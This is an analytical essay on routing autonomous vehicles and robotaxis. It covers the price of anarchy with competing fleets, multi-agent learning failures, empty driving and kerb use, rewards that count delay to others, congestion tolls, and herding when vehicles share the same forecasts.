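If the fleet moves one more vehicle to the town road, the vehicle saves the hour it would have spent on the ring road. It spends X hours on the town road instead and adds y hours to the trips of the fleet's other vehicles there. The fleet therefore keeps moving vehicles until X + y = 1. Since the fleets are equal, y = X/n, which gives

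X = n/(n + 1), and an average travel time of 1 − n/(n + 1)² hours.

| Number of equal fleets | Share of traffic on the town road | Average trip, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 59.4 |

With one fleet, the average travel time is optimal. With two, it is 7/9 of an hour, which is close to the optimum, and it approaches a full hour as the number of fleets, n, grows. The number of vehicles does not appear in the formula. A single fleet bears all the delay its vehicles cause, whether it has 400 or 4,000. With two fleets, half the vehicles on the town road belong to the rival. Half the delay each company causes therefore falls on its rival, and the company ignores it. With a hundred fleets, each ignores 99% of the delay it causes.

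Strictly, n is the number of separate objectives, and the number of owners matters because each owner usually has a single objective. Taxis programmed to minimise their own travel times compete with each other even if one company owns them all, as do shuttles rewarded only for the passengers they carry themselves. A fleet of 4,000 such taxis would do almost as badly as 4,000 independent drivers.

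Cominetti and colleagues prove that adding competitors makes equilibria less efficient when all the fleets are equal and travel between the same two places, but in other cases putting more traffic under common control can do harm. In one of their examples, company A has two units of traffic and company B has three. Each company has its own road, and both can use a third. A trip takes x hours on A's road or the shared road and 2x hours on B's road, where x is the traffic on that road.

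If every vehicle chooses its own route, all of A's traffic stays on A's road, while B puts two units on the shared road and one on its own. Every trip takes two hours, and the total travel time of 10 is also the optimum. If the companies choose the routes, A moves about a quarter of its traffic to the shared road. This shortens the trips of the vehicles still on A's road, but much of the new delay falls on B, and the total rises to about 10.47. Cominetti and colleagues also describe a network in which one large company shares a road with many small users. The price of anarchy there is 1.341, slightly above the limit of 4/3 for small users alone. They prove that the price of anarchy cannot exceed 3/2 when delays are linear.

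### When competition between planners helps

*When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) also uses Pigou's roads, but concludes that an optimal outcome requires several competing planners. Each planner is a company that assigns routes to its share of the vehicles. The important difference is that the vehicles can disobey. A person sent down the ring road may take over manually and use the town road, which saves half an hour when traffic is split evenly between the two roads.

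Geffner and colleagues therefore look for a way of assigning routes, day after day, that meets four conditions:

- No group of vehicles gains by leaving its assigned routes.
- No planner gains by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs.
- Traffic always returns to the system optimum eventually.
- No planner ever uses a plan that it could change to the benefit of all planners on the same day. This excludes punishments that hurt everyone, including the planner that carries them out.

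In this solution, the planners start with the even split. Each planner sends half its vehicles down each road and rotates them, so that every vehicle averages 45 minutes over time. If too much traffic appears on the town road, all the planners switch for a number of days to the selfish plan from the fleet calculation. They then return to the even split, unless new violations prolong this punishment.

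With four equal fleets, for example, the selfish plan puts 4/5 of the traffic on the town road, which then takes 48 minutes. A vehicle that disobeys saves at most 30 minutes on the first day. During the punishment, its trip takes at least 48 minutes a day, even on the town road, instead of its usual average of 45. It loses at least three minutes a day, so the punishment has to last more than ten days to outweigh the gain. Geffner and colleagues' rule gives twelve days. Disobeying is then not worthwhile, provided the people in the vehicles care enough about later days.

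The same calculation shows why the scheme needs competition. Two equal fleets following the selfish plan put only 2/3 of the traffic on the town road, which then takes 40 minutes. Someone who always takes that road does better during the punishment than by obeying, so the threat is useless. A single planner has an even weaker threat, because its own best plan leaves the town road at 30 minutes. It could punish disobedience by crowding the town road with its vehicles, but that would hurt all its own passengers, which the fourth condition forbids.

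The scheme generally works only if the selfish plan puts more than 3/4 of the traffic on the town road. Three equal fleets put exactly 3/4 of it there, and a modified version of the scheme still works for them. Geffner and colleagues prove that a solution exists whenever every planner controls less than a quarter of the traffic, and that none exists if there are only two planners or if one controls more than half. For instance, with one fleet of 60% and four of 10%, the selfish plan puts 70% of the traffic on the town road, which is too little.

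This result is consistent with the fleet calculation because the two concern different situations. In the calculation, vehicles obey and companies do not react to what happened on earlier days, so more competition means more congestion. In the repeated game, the threat of that congestion deters vehicles from disobeying, and the threat is stronger when there are more planners. A company whose vehicles always follow its instructions does not need this threat and can reach 45 minutes on its own.

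By the same reasoning, even two companies with obedient vehicles could keep to the even split if they were patient enough. If they reverted to their selfish plans, each company's trips would take 1.7 minutes longer, and that prospect could deter both from cheating. Price-fixing cartels use similar threats, although here passengers would benefit.

The exact thresholds hold only for Pigou's two roads. Geffner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that other networks have similar thresholds. Their scheme also requires all the planners to follow the same rule and to notice when traffic exceeds the plan. The scheme shows that competing companies could reach the optimum, but it gives no reason to expect them to find this arrangement by themselves.

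### Vehicles that learn at the same time

All these models assume that the players reach an equilibrium, but vehicles that learn their routes by trial and reward may not. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, using a traffic simulator with 22 drivers and two routes. Traffic on the shorter route has to give way at a junction, while traffic on the slightly longer one has priority.

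At first, all 22 drivers were simulated humans. Over 200 days they tried the routes, remembered how long each took, and settled on the short one. The researchers then replaced ten of them with learning vehicles and kept the other twelve on the routes they had learned. Each learning vehicle could observe which routes earlier drivers had taken, and it received a higher reward for arriving sooner.

The researchers used three learning algorithms. UCB (upper confidence bound) keeps a running score for each route and adds a bonus for routes it has tried less often. IDQN (independent deep Q-learning) gives each vehicle its own neural network, which treats the other vehicles as part of the surroundings. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains the vehicles together but lets each decide alone afterwards.

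With the selfish reward, none of the three led all the vehicles back to the short route. The researchers then added a second term to the reward that penalised each vehicle for the delay it caused others. They measured this delay by removing the vehicle, running the same day again, and comparing the other vehicles' travel times. The table gives average travel times in seconds after training, in runs without random variation in traffic.

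| Algorithm | Learning vehicles, selfish reward | Learning vehicles, delay to all drivers counted | Human drivers, selfish reward | Human drivers, delay to all drivers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

The learning vehicles themselves arrived earlier when their reward included the delay to others. The results were almost the same when the reward counted only the delay to other learning vehicles, and random variation in traffic did not change the pattern. Human drivers still had shorter trips than the learning vehicles. Nearly everyone was using the same route by then, so the difference was probably due to when they departed.

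Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of routes that the ten vehicles could choose and found only one equilibrium, with every vehicle on the short route. This is also the system optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1, and perfectly informed selfish vehicles would have stayed there. The loss came from the way the vehicles learned, whereas in Pigou's example it comes from selfish drivers' incentives, which lead away from the optimum. The vehicles' failure is therefore closer to miscoordination than to conflict, even though each vehicle had its own objective.

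Learning is difficult because each learner's surroundings keep changing. A single learner among drivers with fixed habits gets similar results each time it repeats a choice. With ten learners, one learner's travel time on the short route depends on what the other nine try that day. They will try something else the next day, so the first learner's earlier experience goes out of date as they learn.

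The junction makes this worse. On one sample day, a vehicle on the short route lost 21 seconds to a priority-route vehicle that departed before it and 9.6 seconds to one that departed after it. While some vehicles try the priority route, the short route therefore seems slower than it would be if everyone used it. Others may then switch, making the short route seem even slower. Penalising vehicles for delaying others probably breaks this cycle, because a vehicle that tries the priority route gets a bad result immediately, even if its own trip was fast.

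These runs penalised delays to other drivers very heavily. The researchers capped the score for each delayed driver at 1 but then multiplied it by 200, so delaying one driver by a few seconds counted about as much as 200 seconds of the vehicle's own time. Each vehicle's score therefore depended almost entirely on avoiding delays to others, and the vehicles learned quickly as a result. In some runs they came close to the optimum within 100 days.

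Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) varied the number of learners in an earlier study of the same two routes, *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*. A single learner always found the best route, whichever algorithm it used. Some algorithms began to fail with three to five learners. With ten, only two of seven algorithms settled on the best route, and they needed thousands of simulated days. MAPPO was one of the two, so it may have failed in the later study only because training was much shorter. In a real city, however, thousands of days of training would disrupt traffic for years.

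The earlier study also shows that the outcome depends on the other drivers. If all 22 are free to choose, there are two equilibria, one with everyone on the short route and an average trip of 53.1 seconds, and one with everyone on the priority route and an average of 65.9 seconds. When the human drivers could also adapt while the vehicles were learning, the two successful algorithms still settled, but on the worse equilibrium. The later study ruled this out by fixing the human drivers' routes.

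The benefit of counting delay to others was much smaller on a real street map. Psarou and colleagues repeated the later experiment in Saint-Arnoult, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ, with ten learning vehicles among 111 travellers. Six of the ten had shorter trips and four had longer ones. Everyone's total travel time fell by about 5 seconds out of 27,494, which could be chance, because the totals in the selfish runs had a standard deviation of almost 16 seconds. The training was short, and Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) have since run much longer tests in Ingolstadt and Provins, reported in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*.

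Simultaneous learning can also fail on roads simpler than these, and for this there is a proof. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, consider two roads on which the delay is proportional to the traffic, so that the equilibrium is again the optimum. Every day, each driver becomes more likely to choose the road that was faster the day before. If x is the share of drivers on one of the roads today, tomorrow's share is

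x ÷ (x + (1 − x) · e^(a(x − b))),

where b is the share at equilibrium and a grows with both the total traffic and the speed of learning. Suppose that the roads are identical, so b is 1/2, and 60% of the drivers start on one of them. If a is 4, the share falls to about 50% the next day and stays there. If a is 10, it goes from 60% to 36%, then to 70%, 24% and 81%, and it ends up alternating between roughly 85% and 15%. The drivers leave the crowded road in such numbers that they crowd the other one.

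The average delay in this last case is about 50% above the optimum, and it approaches twice the optimum as traffic gets heavier. If the roads are not identical, heavy enough traffic makes the share of traffic on each road vary chaotically from day to day. When drivers learn more slowly, it takes more traffic to cause this, but it still happens. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the proof to a much larger class of learning rules. The model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because all its drivers react to the same news in the same way at the same moment, which is also a form of herding.

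These swings are easy to miss in summary figures because, over a long period, each road carries exactly its equilibrium share on average. Monthly traffic counts would show two identical roads carrying equal traffic, even if one or the other was jammed every day.

A single learner avoids this problem because no other learner changes its surroundings. Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, trained one controller to route all the autonomous cars in a simulation, while human drivers chose routes selfishly. On parallel roads, the controller brought traffic to the best possible equilibrium, even from a congested start or after an accident. Because it was rewarded for low congestion for everyone, the test does not separate the effect of that reward from the effect of having only one learner.

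If robotaxi companies trained their routing software this way, there would be one learner per company rather than one per car. Two companies would be fewer than the three to five learners at which the trouble began in the two-route simulation. But each of those learners controlled only one of 22 cars, whereas a large company that changed its routing overnight would reroute thousands of vehicles at once.

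## Free-riding on road space and on other vehicles' restraint

Most ways of reducing congestion require some vehicles to accept a slower trip so that others can go faster. In Pigou's example, half the drivers stay on the ring road, and anyone who leaves it for the half-empty town road benefits from the others' restraint. A vehicle can also free-ride when nobody is holding back, by using something valuable for free, such as a street it circles while waiting for its next passenger. Robotaxis already use streets and kerbs in this way, so operators have records of it. The evidence on vehicles exploiting others' restraint comes from simulations and theory.

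### Empty driving and the free kerb

After dropping off a passenger, a robotaxi can keep moving, wait at the kerb or go to a car park. The operator pays for electricity and wear on every empty mile, but on most streets it pays nothing for the road space the car uses or the delay to traffic behind it.

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* adds up the mileage that Waymo had to report to its California regulator for August 2023 to December 2025. The cars drove 86 million miles in that period, 53.6% of them with a passenger. Empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8. By the end of 2025 a car waited about 18 minutes between trips, against an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period. The share of miles spent driving to pickups fell slowly, probably because a larger fleet has more cars near each passenger, but the share spent repositioning and waiting for requests showed no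 trend. Parked cars add no miles, so these records do not show how much kerb space the idle cars took up.

In Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), Arielle Fleisher, a policy research manager at Waymo, argues that the company has good reason to cut empty driving because a fleet owner bears the cost of every empty mile, while conventional ride-hailing platforms pass that cost on to their drivers. Waymo does bear the costs of electricity, wear and accident risk, but neither Waymo nor an Uber driver pays for the delay that empty driving causes to buses and other cars.

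Driving empty can also bring in business, because a car that keeps moving towards likely customers may reach the next one sooner. Argonne National Laboratory's *Rideshare Empty VMT Reduction* reports a simulation of ride-hailing in Austin in which parking between trips cut empty miles by 25% in dense areas but made passengers wait 18% longer. The company and its passengers benefit from the shorter waits when cars cruise instead of parking, while everyone on the road bears the extra traffic. However, the simulation by Winter and colleagues showed that cruising does not always benefit the operator.

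Waymo asked researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley to estimate how much driving robotaxis avoid by waiting at the kerb. They simulated San Francisco with 1,700 robotaxis and 68,000 trips a day. Hubbard (2026) interviewed one of them, Michael Hyland, in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*. Without kerb waiting, the fleet drove 564,650 km a day, which according to Hyland was 60% more than with it. Waiting therefore cuts the total by about 37%, to roughly 353,000 km, or from 332 km per car to 208. Hubbard's introduction gives the reduction as nearly 60%, apparently by mistaking the 60% increase for a reduction of the same size. Fleisher's figure of more than 60% covers only empty miles, so it is compatible with Hyland's.

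The size of the effect depends on what the cars do when they cannot wait. In the simulation, the software sends them on short "fake" trips around places where it expects demand, so circling under the ban is built into the model. The model did move empty cars to off-street car parks in quiet periods, according to Fleisher, but a company facing a real ban might rent more off-street parking or run fewer cars. A narrower rule that kept the cars out of residential areas and metered spaces raised empty travel by only 5.4%, according to Autofleet, the company that makes the simulator. The study did not model congestion, so it measures the extra distance but not the resulting delay.

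Chris Kucera, a transport advocate, replied to Fleisher in Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) and noted that Waymo had funded the study. Hyland says that Waymo helped to design the experiments but supplied no data beyond the rough size of its fleet, and that the researchers made the final choices and reran nothing at its request. Autofleet, however, writes that the analysis used Waymo's data. Whoever is right, the direction of the result would hardly change, because a car that is not allowed to stop has to keep driving. Kucera's more important objection is that San Francisco does not ban kerb waiting. The roughly 200,000 km is therefore driving that a ban would add, and the city could not save it by giving Waymo new rights.

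According to Fleisher, Waymo limits its use of the kerb by preferring off-street car parks and allowing only one waiting car per block face (one side of a street between two junctions). This limit is voluntary, and a competitor without one would profit from the space Waymo left free. Kucera would rather charge operators for using the kerb, and expects a modest fee to cost them less than driving empty.

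### When driving is cheaper than parking

A kerb fee keeps a cost-minimising car off the road only if parking costs less than driving. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, estimated the cost of driving in downtown San Francisco, where drivers who paid for parking paid an average of $2.94 an hour. A driverless electric car cruising at 14 km/h, the average afternoon speed on the main streets, would cost its owner $1.98 an hour. At these prices, a kerb fee of $3 an hour would send the car back into traffic. A robotaxi with expensive sensors probably costs more to run, in which case the fee could be higher without having this effect.

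Slow driving is cheaper still, because a car that covers fewer kilometres in an hour uses less energy and wears less. At 2 km/h, cruising costs only $0.48 an hour, so a car that only has to pass the time benefits from a traffic jam. Millard-Ball tested this in a traffic simulation in which each waiting car took the slowest street at every junction, avoiding streets so jammed that it might not get back to its owner in time. The cars exchanged no messages, but they gathered on the same few streets. With 4,000 of them, less than 15% of the number that park downtown at the busiest time, the average speed fell below 2 km/h. Choosing the slowest streets cut speeds by about 5 km/h compared with turning at random.

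Millard-Ball then worked out the cheapest option for each of 86,453 daily trips downtown. Each car could park for a fee, find a free space farther out, go home or cruise. Cruising was cheapest for 40% of trips, and the average cost of parking fell from $4.66 per trip to $0.48. If people responded to this drop as they have to other changes in parking fees, car travel to, from and within the area would roughly double, mostly because more people would drive.

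The simulated cars were privately owned and waited hours for their owners, on streets with no other traffic. A robotaxi stuck at 2 km/h cannot reach its next passenger, so its company has less to gain from a jam. Millard-Ball expects shared fleets to reduce the problem but not end it, because a fleet large enough for rush hour has idle cars at midday.

Millard-Ball proposes two charges to discourage both cruising and crawling, one for the time a vehicle spends on a public street, parked or moving, and one for distance or energy. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, a time charge of $3.52 an hour on cruising cars makes the two cost the same. A parking fee alone encourages cruising, and a distance charge alone encourages slow driving, a problem much like that of the Trento fares, which left out delay. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* recommends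 that cities update their parking policies and explore fees on vehicle miles. Fleisher objects that the study assumes as much empty driving in New York as in California, although the next passenger is usually closer in a denser city.

### A reward that includes other people's delay

A developer can also include a penalty for harm to others in a vehicle's objective. After testing this idea on two routes, Psarou and colleagues ran longer tests on the street networks of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins, with 523. At first all the vehicles have human drivers, who each choose among four routes for 300 simulated days. Some of the vehicles then become autonomous and learn for 10,000 days, while the remaining drivers keep choosing routes with the same probabilities. The results come from a further 100 days without learning.

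Each autonomous car learns to maximise the reward

r = −(own travel time) − β × (marginal cost).

As in the two-route tests, the marginal cost is the total time that other vehicles save when the researchers rerun the day without the car, keeping every other vehicle's route and departure time the same.

The number β sets how much this delay counts, and a car with β = 0 is selfish. Suppose a car's trip takes 300 seconds and delays others by 40 seconds in total. With β = 0.1, its reward is −304. Another route takes 302 seconds but delays others by only 10, for a reward of −303, so the car learns to prefer it. In general, with β = 0.1 a car should give up one second of its own time only if this saves others more than ten.

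The table shows results for Ingolstadt with 40% autonomous cars. "Considerate" cars are those trained with β = 0.1. Each figure is the percentage change in travel time from before the autonomous cars arrived, where a plus sign means shorter trips, followed by the standard deviation across three repetitions.

| Which autonomous cars were considerate | Human drivers | Considerate cars | Selfish autonomous cars | All vehicles |
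|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66 ± 0.19 | – | +3.74 ± 0.75 | +0.50 ± 0.41 |
| All | −1.06 ± 0.17 | +3.79 ± 0.71 | – | +0.88 ± 0.39 |
| The 50% with most influence on traffic | −1.17 ± 0.18 | +3.51 ± 0.74 | +4.05 ± 0.70 | +0.81 ± 0.39 |
| The 40% with most influence | −1.25 ± 0.17 | +3.30 ± 0.75 | +4.10 ± 0.72 | +0.76 ± 0.38 |
| The 10% with most influence | −1.50 ± 0.19 | −0.18 ± 0.70 | +4.21 ± 0.74 | +0.61 ± 0.40 |
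| A random 10% | −1.60 ± 0.18 | +3.45 ± 0.70 | +3.78 ± 0.72 | +0.54 ± 0.39 |

Selfish routing shortened the autonomous cars' trips and lengthened everyone else's. When all the autonomous cars were considerate, the human drivers' loss shrank by 0.60 percentage points. This difference is more than three times the standard deviation of either figure, so the effect is probably real, although there were only three repetitions.

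The autonomous cars' own gain rose from 3.74% to 3.79%. Psarou and colleagues conclude that the cars are better off behaving considerately, but a difference of 0.05 points is small when repetitions vary by 0.7. They report the same pattern in Provins and with other shares of autonomous cars, which gives some support to the direction of the change. A safer conclusion is that behaving considerately did not measurably reduce the cars' gain on average.

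The 0.38-point improvement for all vehicles is also within the spread, at about one standard deviation. Human drivers account for 0.36 points of it, after weighting by their 60% share of the traffic. The total is therefore uncertain mainly because the autonomous cars may have had a loss too small to distinguish from the noise.

Human drivers benefited from the autonomous cars' restraint without restraining themselves. But their trips were still 1.06% longer than before the autonomous cars were introduced, so it would be odd to call them free-riders. The autonomous cars have a stronger incentive to free-ride.

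### What restraint costs

Psarou and colleagues identified the most influential cars by sampling 800,000 combinations of routes and calculating how much average total travel time varied with each car's route. When only the most influential 10% of cars were considerate, their trips became 0.18% longer than before the switch to autonomous driving, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. A developer comparing these figures would have a strong reason to choose the selfish reward.

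That comparison probably exaggerates how much cars lose through restraint, since the influential cars differ from the rest. Their trips may use the most crowded roads, where even a selfish car has little to gain. The average for all autonomous cars in this test was 3.78%, no lower than when every car was selfish. If restraint had lowered each influential car's result by four points, the average would have fallen by about 0.4 points, unless the selfish cars had gained the same amount in total. The selfish cars may have gained that much, or the influential cars may have been doing badly even without restraint. Only results for the same cars under the selfish reward could show which explanation is right.

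The test with a random 10% of cars avoids the problem, because those cars should be much like the others. The considerate cars gained 3.45% and the selfish ones 3.78%. The difference of 0.33 percentage points, about two seconds on a ten-minute trip, is a better estimate of the time a car loses by showing restraint, but it is less than half a standard deviation and could be zero.

A vehicle may leave restraint to others even if it would lose little by holding back, because most of the benefit goes to other road users. The random 10% reduced the human drivers' loss by 0.06 points, a tenth of what all the cars achieved. The influential 10% reduced it by 0.16 points, just over a quarter. Both differences are within the spread, but the larger reduction from the influential cars is plausible because they were chosen for their effect on traffic.

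If one company owned all the autonomous cars, it could hold some back and lose nothing on average. A company that owned a tenth of them would bear the full disadvantage of holding its cars back, while human drivers and its competitors received most of the benefit. The Ingolstadt simulations had no rival companies, so any prediction about whether one would defect is an inference from these incentives.

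### Why more consideration made traffic worse

Doubling β to 0.2 in Ingolstadt improved the human drivers' result by only another 0.1 points and worsened the autonomous cars' by 1.3. The result for all vehicles fell by 0.5 points, which left it below the result with selfish cars by a small margin that is within the spread. With β at 0.5 in Ingolstadt or 1 in Provins, the autonomous cars and the system as a whole did worse. Psarou and colleagues do not give a cause.

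The basic theory predicts the opposite. When β is 1, a car's own travel time plus its marginal cost equals the amount its presence adds to everyone's total travel time. The car cannot change what the total would have been without it, so whatever improves its reward also lowers the total. If human drivers' habits stay fixed, autonomous cars that learned perfectly should therefore do best for the system at β = 1, and intermediate values should give intermediate results.

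The cars probably learned badly because their rewards were noisy. The marginal cost adds up small changes in the travel times of 1,034 other vehicles. Removing one car may let another catch a green light, and a few such chance effects can outweigh the real difference between two routes. A larger β magnifies this noise and makes the car's own travel time, which is easier to learn from, count for less. The results at β = 0.2 fit this explanation. At that setting, a car should give up a second only if it saves others at least five, yet the autonomous cars lost far more time than the human drivers gained. In the two-route tests of *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a much heavier weight on delay helped, but each car could affect only 21 others. Repeating the Ingolstadt runs with less noise in the marginal cost would test this explanation.

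Human drivers outside the simulation change their routes, which creates another danger. Brown (2020) proved in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* that a mixture of considerate and selfish traffic can do worse than purely selfish traffic.

Suppose half the cars are considerate and half selfish. All can use a shared street, which takes 2x hours when a share x of the traffic is on it. The selfish cars can also use a motorway that always takes an hour, and the considerate cars can use a country road that always takes an hour and a half. If every car behaved selfishly, those without access to the motorway would all take the shared street, the others would take the motorway, and every trip would last an hour.

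A considerate car on the shared street spends an hour there and adds another hour of delay to the rest. It counts both hours, so it moves to the country road, which takes 90 minutes. Selfish cars then come over from the motorway and fill the gap, so the shared street still takes an hour. In the end, all the considerate cars take 90 minutes and the selfish ones still take 60, so the considerate cars' move shortens nobody's trip.

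The average trip in this example is 25% longer than with selfish traffic alone. As the time on the country road approaches two hours, the increase approaches 50%, which is Brown's limit for linear delays. This is more than the one-third increase that selfish traffic alone can cause over the best possible routing. The worst case always has equal numbers of considerate and selfish cars, and if delay grows with the p-th power of traffic, total travel time can reach 1 + p/2 times the selfish level. These limits apply to the worst possible networks, so they don't predict delays in a real city.

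*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) gives conditions that rule out this harm. If the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side, every car is free to use every route, and no part of the network can produce Braess's paradox, then adding considerate cars never increases total travel time. In the example, considerate cars with access to the motorway would take it and lose nothing. But vehicles in Ingolstadt travel between 306 pairs of places, so they do not share routes and the guarantee does not apply. The simulated human drivers there could not fill the space that considerate cars left, so the benefit of 0.60 points may not last once real drivers respond.

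A stable outcome may not even exist. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) models traffic as individual vehicles and describes cases with altruistic agents where some vehicle always has an incentive to switch routes. However, a stable outcome always exists when delays increase linearly with traffic.

### Tolls equal to marginal cost

Economists' standard reply to free-riding is to charge each vehicle for the delay it causes. If a road takes ℓ(x) hours when x vehicles use it, the toll, measured in time, is

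x × ℓ′(x),

the number of vehicles multiplied by the delay that one more vehicle adds to each. If 600 cars are using a road and another car slows each of them by 0.05 seconds, the toll is worth 30 seconds. For people who value their time at $20 an hour, that is about 17 cents. A selfish car that pays this toll has the same reason to avoid the road as a considerate one. Tolls therefore do not depend on a developer's goodwill, and a company cannot gain an advantage by leaving restraint to its rivals.

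To set the toll, an authority needs to know how many vehicles are on each road, which roads each vehicle uses, and how much delay one more vehicle would add. Sensors can count vehicles and time their trips, but they cannot measure how long those trips would have taken with one car fewer. In the Ingolstadt simulation, the researchers measured this by rerunning the day without one car, which took 4.14 million extra runs for about 414 cars over 10,000 days of training. Limiting the calculation to the 40% most influential cars reduced the number to about 2.46 million, including the 800,000 samples needed to rank them, and kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. Nobody can rerun a day on a real street, so the authority would have to estimate the delay from past traffic. It would need only one estimate per road at any given time, though, since all the vehicles there pay the same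 toll.

The authority must also know how much people will pay to save time. Brown notes that the toll is certain to produce the system optimum only if everyone values time equally. With a single toll, people who care a lot about money may make long detours while others barely notice the charge. If some people ignore it altogether, congestion can be considerably worse than without tolls, as it was in the three-road example.

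Few cities charge for driving in their centres. Millard-Ball names London, Singapore and Stockholm, and New York has since joined them. In 2019 Millard-Ball saw an opportunity to introduce a charge before autonomous cars had owners who would oppose it. By 2026 Waymo had thousands of cars and was arguing publicly for access to the kerb. San Francisco also cannot limit the fleet itself because, as Kucera points out, state agencies decide how many robotaxis may operate and where.

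Robotaxi companies may also respond to tolls differently from commuters. A company spending investors' money to win customers could pay the toll and keep its cars on the fastest roads, while drivers spending their own money switch to slower ones.

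## Herding: many vehicles making the same choice at once

A toll can remove a selfish vehicle's reason to crowd a road, but vehicles can also crowd a road by accident. If the toll on one road drops, every routing program in the city may switch to that road at the same moment. This herding can happen even when all the vehicles in a fleet serve one objective, and it gets worse the more alike the vehicles are.

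### A forecast that defeats itself

The standard example comes from El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagines 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They can't ask each other about their plans and know only the attendance in earlier weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and stays at home if they expect more.

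Any forecast that all 100 people believe turns out wrong. If it predicts that 30 will go, they all go, and if it predicts 90, nobody does. Drivers have the same problem when they all hear that a road is clear.

Arthur then simulated people who use different forecasts. Each person received a few simple rules at random, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago", and acted on whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance never settled, but it averaged 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and about 60% predicted fewer, although individuals kept changing their rules. Arthur argues that if 70% of the rules predicted more than 60 people for a long time, only about 30 would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, and people would switch to them.

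This works only if the rules differ. Arthur notes that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week. If everyone had the same rules and the same attendance record, they would all find the same rule most accurate, so either all 100 would come or none would. A fleet that runs one program on one set of data is close to this case, apart from differences in the vehicles' positions and batteries.

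In 1997, the physicists Challet and Zhang turned the bar problem into the minority game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win a point. If the players are 1,001 taxis choosing between two ranks, at most 500 can win. If 1,000 go to one rank and one goes to the other, only one wins, and 499 more could have won without harming anybody, so large swings in the numbers waste possible wins.

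Each player remembers which side won in the last few rounds and has a few strategies. A strategy gives a choice for every possible record of those rounds. A memory of three rounds allows eight records and therefore 2⁸, or 256, strategies. In the simulations, the swings shrank as the memory grew from six rounds to eight to ten, although every player was selfish. Longer memories allow more varied strategies, so fewer players probably reacted alike. Giving each player more strategies tended to make results worse, and players who switched strategies frequently won less.

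Challet and Zhang also let the population evolve by repeatedly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When they changed one strategy at random in each copy, the swings shrank over time. When the copies were exact, the population filled up with clones, which led to "tremendous waste". A strategy that wins by avoiding the crowd stops working once most players use it. A company could run into the same problem if it installed its most successful taxi's positioning software on all its taxis.

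### How correlation increases the swings in demand

The damage from herding depends on how closely the vehicles' choices are correlated. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) derives a formula for this relationship in a study of language models that share a limited resource, but the formula applies to any group that makes yes-or-no requests.

Suppose that N vehicles each request a charger with probability p. Count a request as 1 and no request as 0. The variance of one vehicle's choice is p(1 − p). If the vehicles choose independently, their variances simply add up to Np(1 − p). If their choices are correlated, each pair adds to the total as well. Let r be the correlation between any two vehicles, which is 0 if their choices are unrelated and 1 if they always match. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, and each adds r × p(1 − p), so

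variance of demand = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If 100 vehicles share 50 chargers and each seeks a charger with probability p = 0.5, average demand equals the number of chargers. If the vehicles choose independently, the variance of demand is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 and the standard deviation is 5. If the correlation between any two vehicles' choices is r = 0.2, the variance is 25 × (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 520 and the standard deviation is about 23.

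A shared forecast can easily produce a correlation of 0.2. Suppose the forecast is equally likely to recommend charging now or waiting, and each vehicle follows it with 45% probability and otherwise chooses independently at random, with equal odds. The correlation between two vehicles is then 0.45², or about 0.2. When the forecast recommends charging, about 72 vehicles arrive and 22 have to queue. When it recommends waiting, about 28 arrive and 22 chargers stand idle. Average demand is still 50, but on average 11 vehicles queue and 11 chargers stand idle, compared with two of each when the vehicles choose independently.

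Variation in demand averages out in a larger fleet when vehicles choose independently, but not when their choices are correlated. The table gives the standard deviation of demand when there are half as many chargers as vehicles and p = 0.5.

| Vehicles | Chargers | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 16 | 52 | 224 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 502 | 2,237 |

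When 10,000 vehicles choose independently, demand typically varies by 1% of the number of chargers. A correlation of 0.01 between their choices, which would be hard to notice in any two vehicles, raises this to 10%, and a correlation of 0.2 raises it to 45%.

Spare capacity is also less useful when choices are correlated. Mori and Johnson point out that lowering p makes overload rarer but leaves more capacity unused. If 100 vehicles each independently request one of the 50 chargers with probability 0.4, ten chargers are spare on average, and demand exceeds 50 only about 2% of the time. With r = 0.2, the standard deviation is still about 22, so the ten spare chargers cover less than half a standard deviation.

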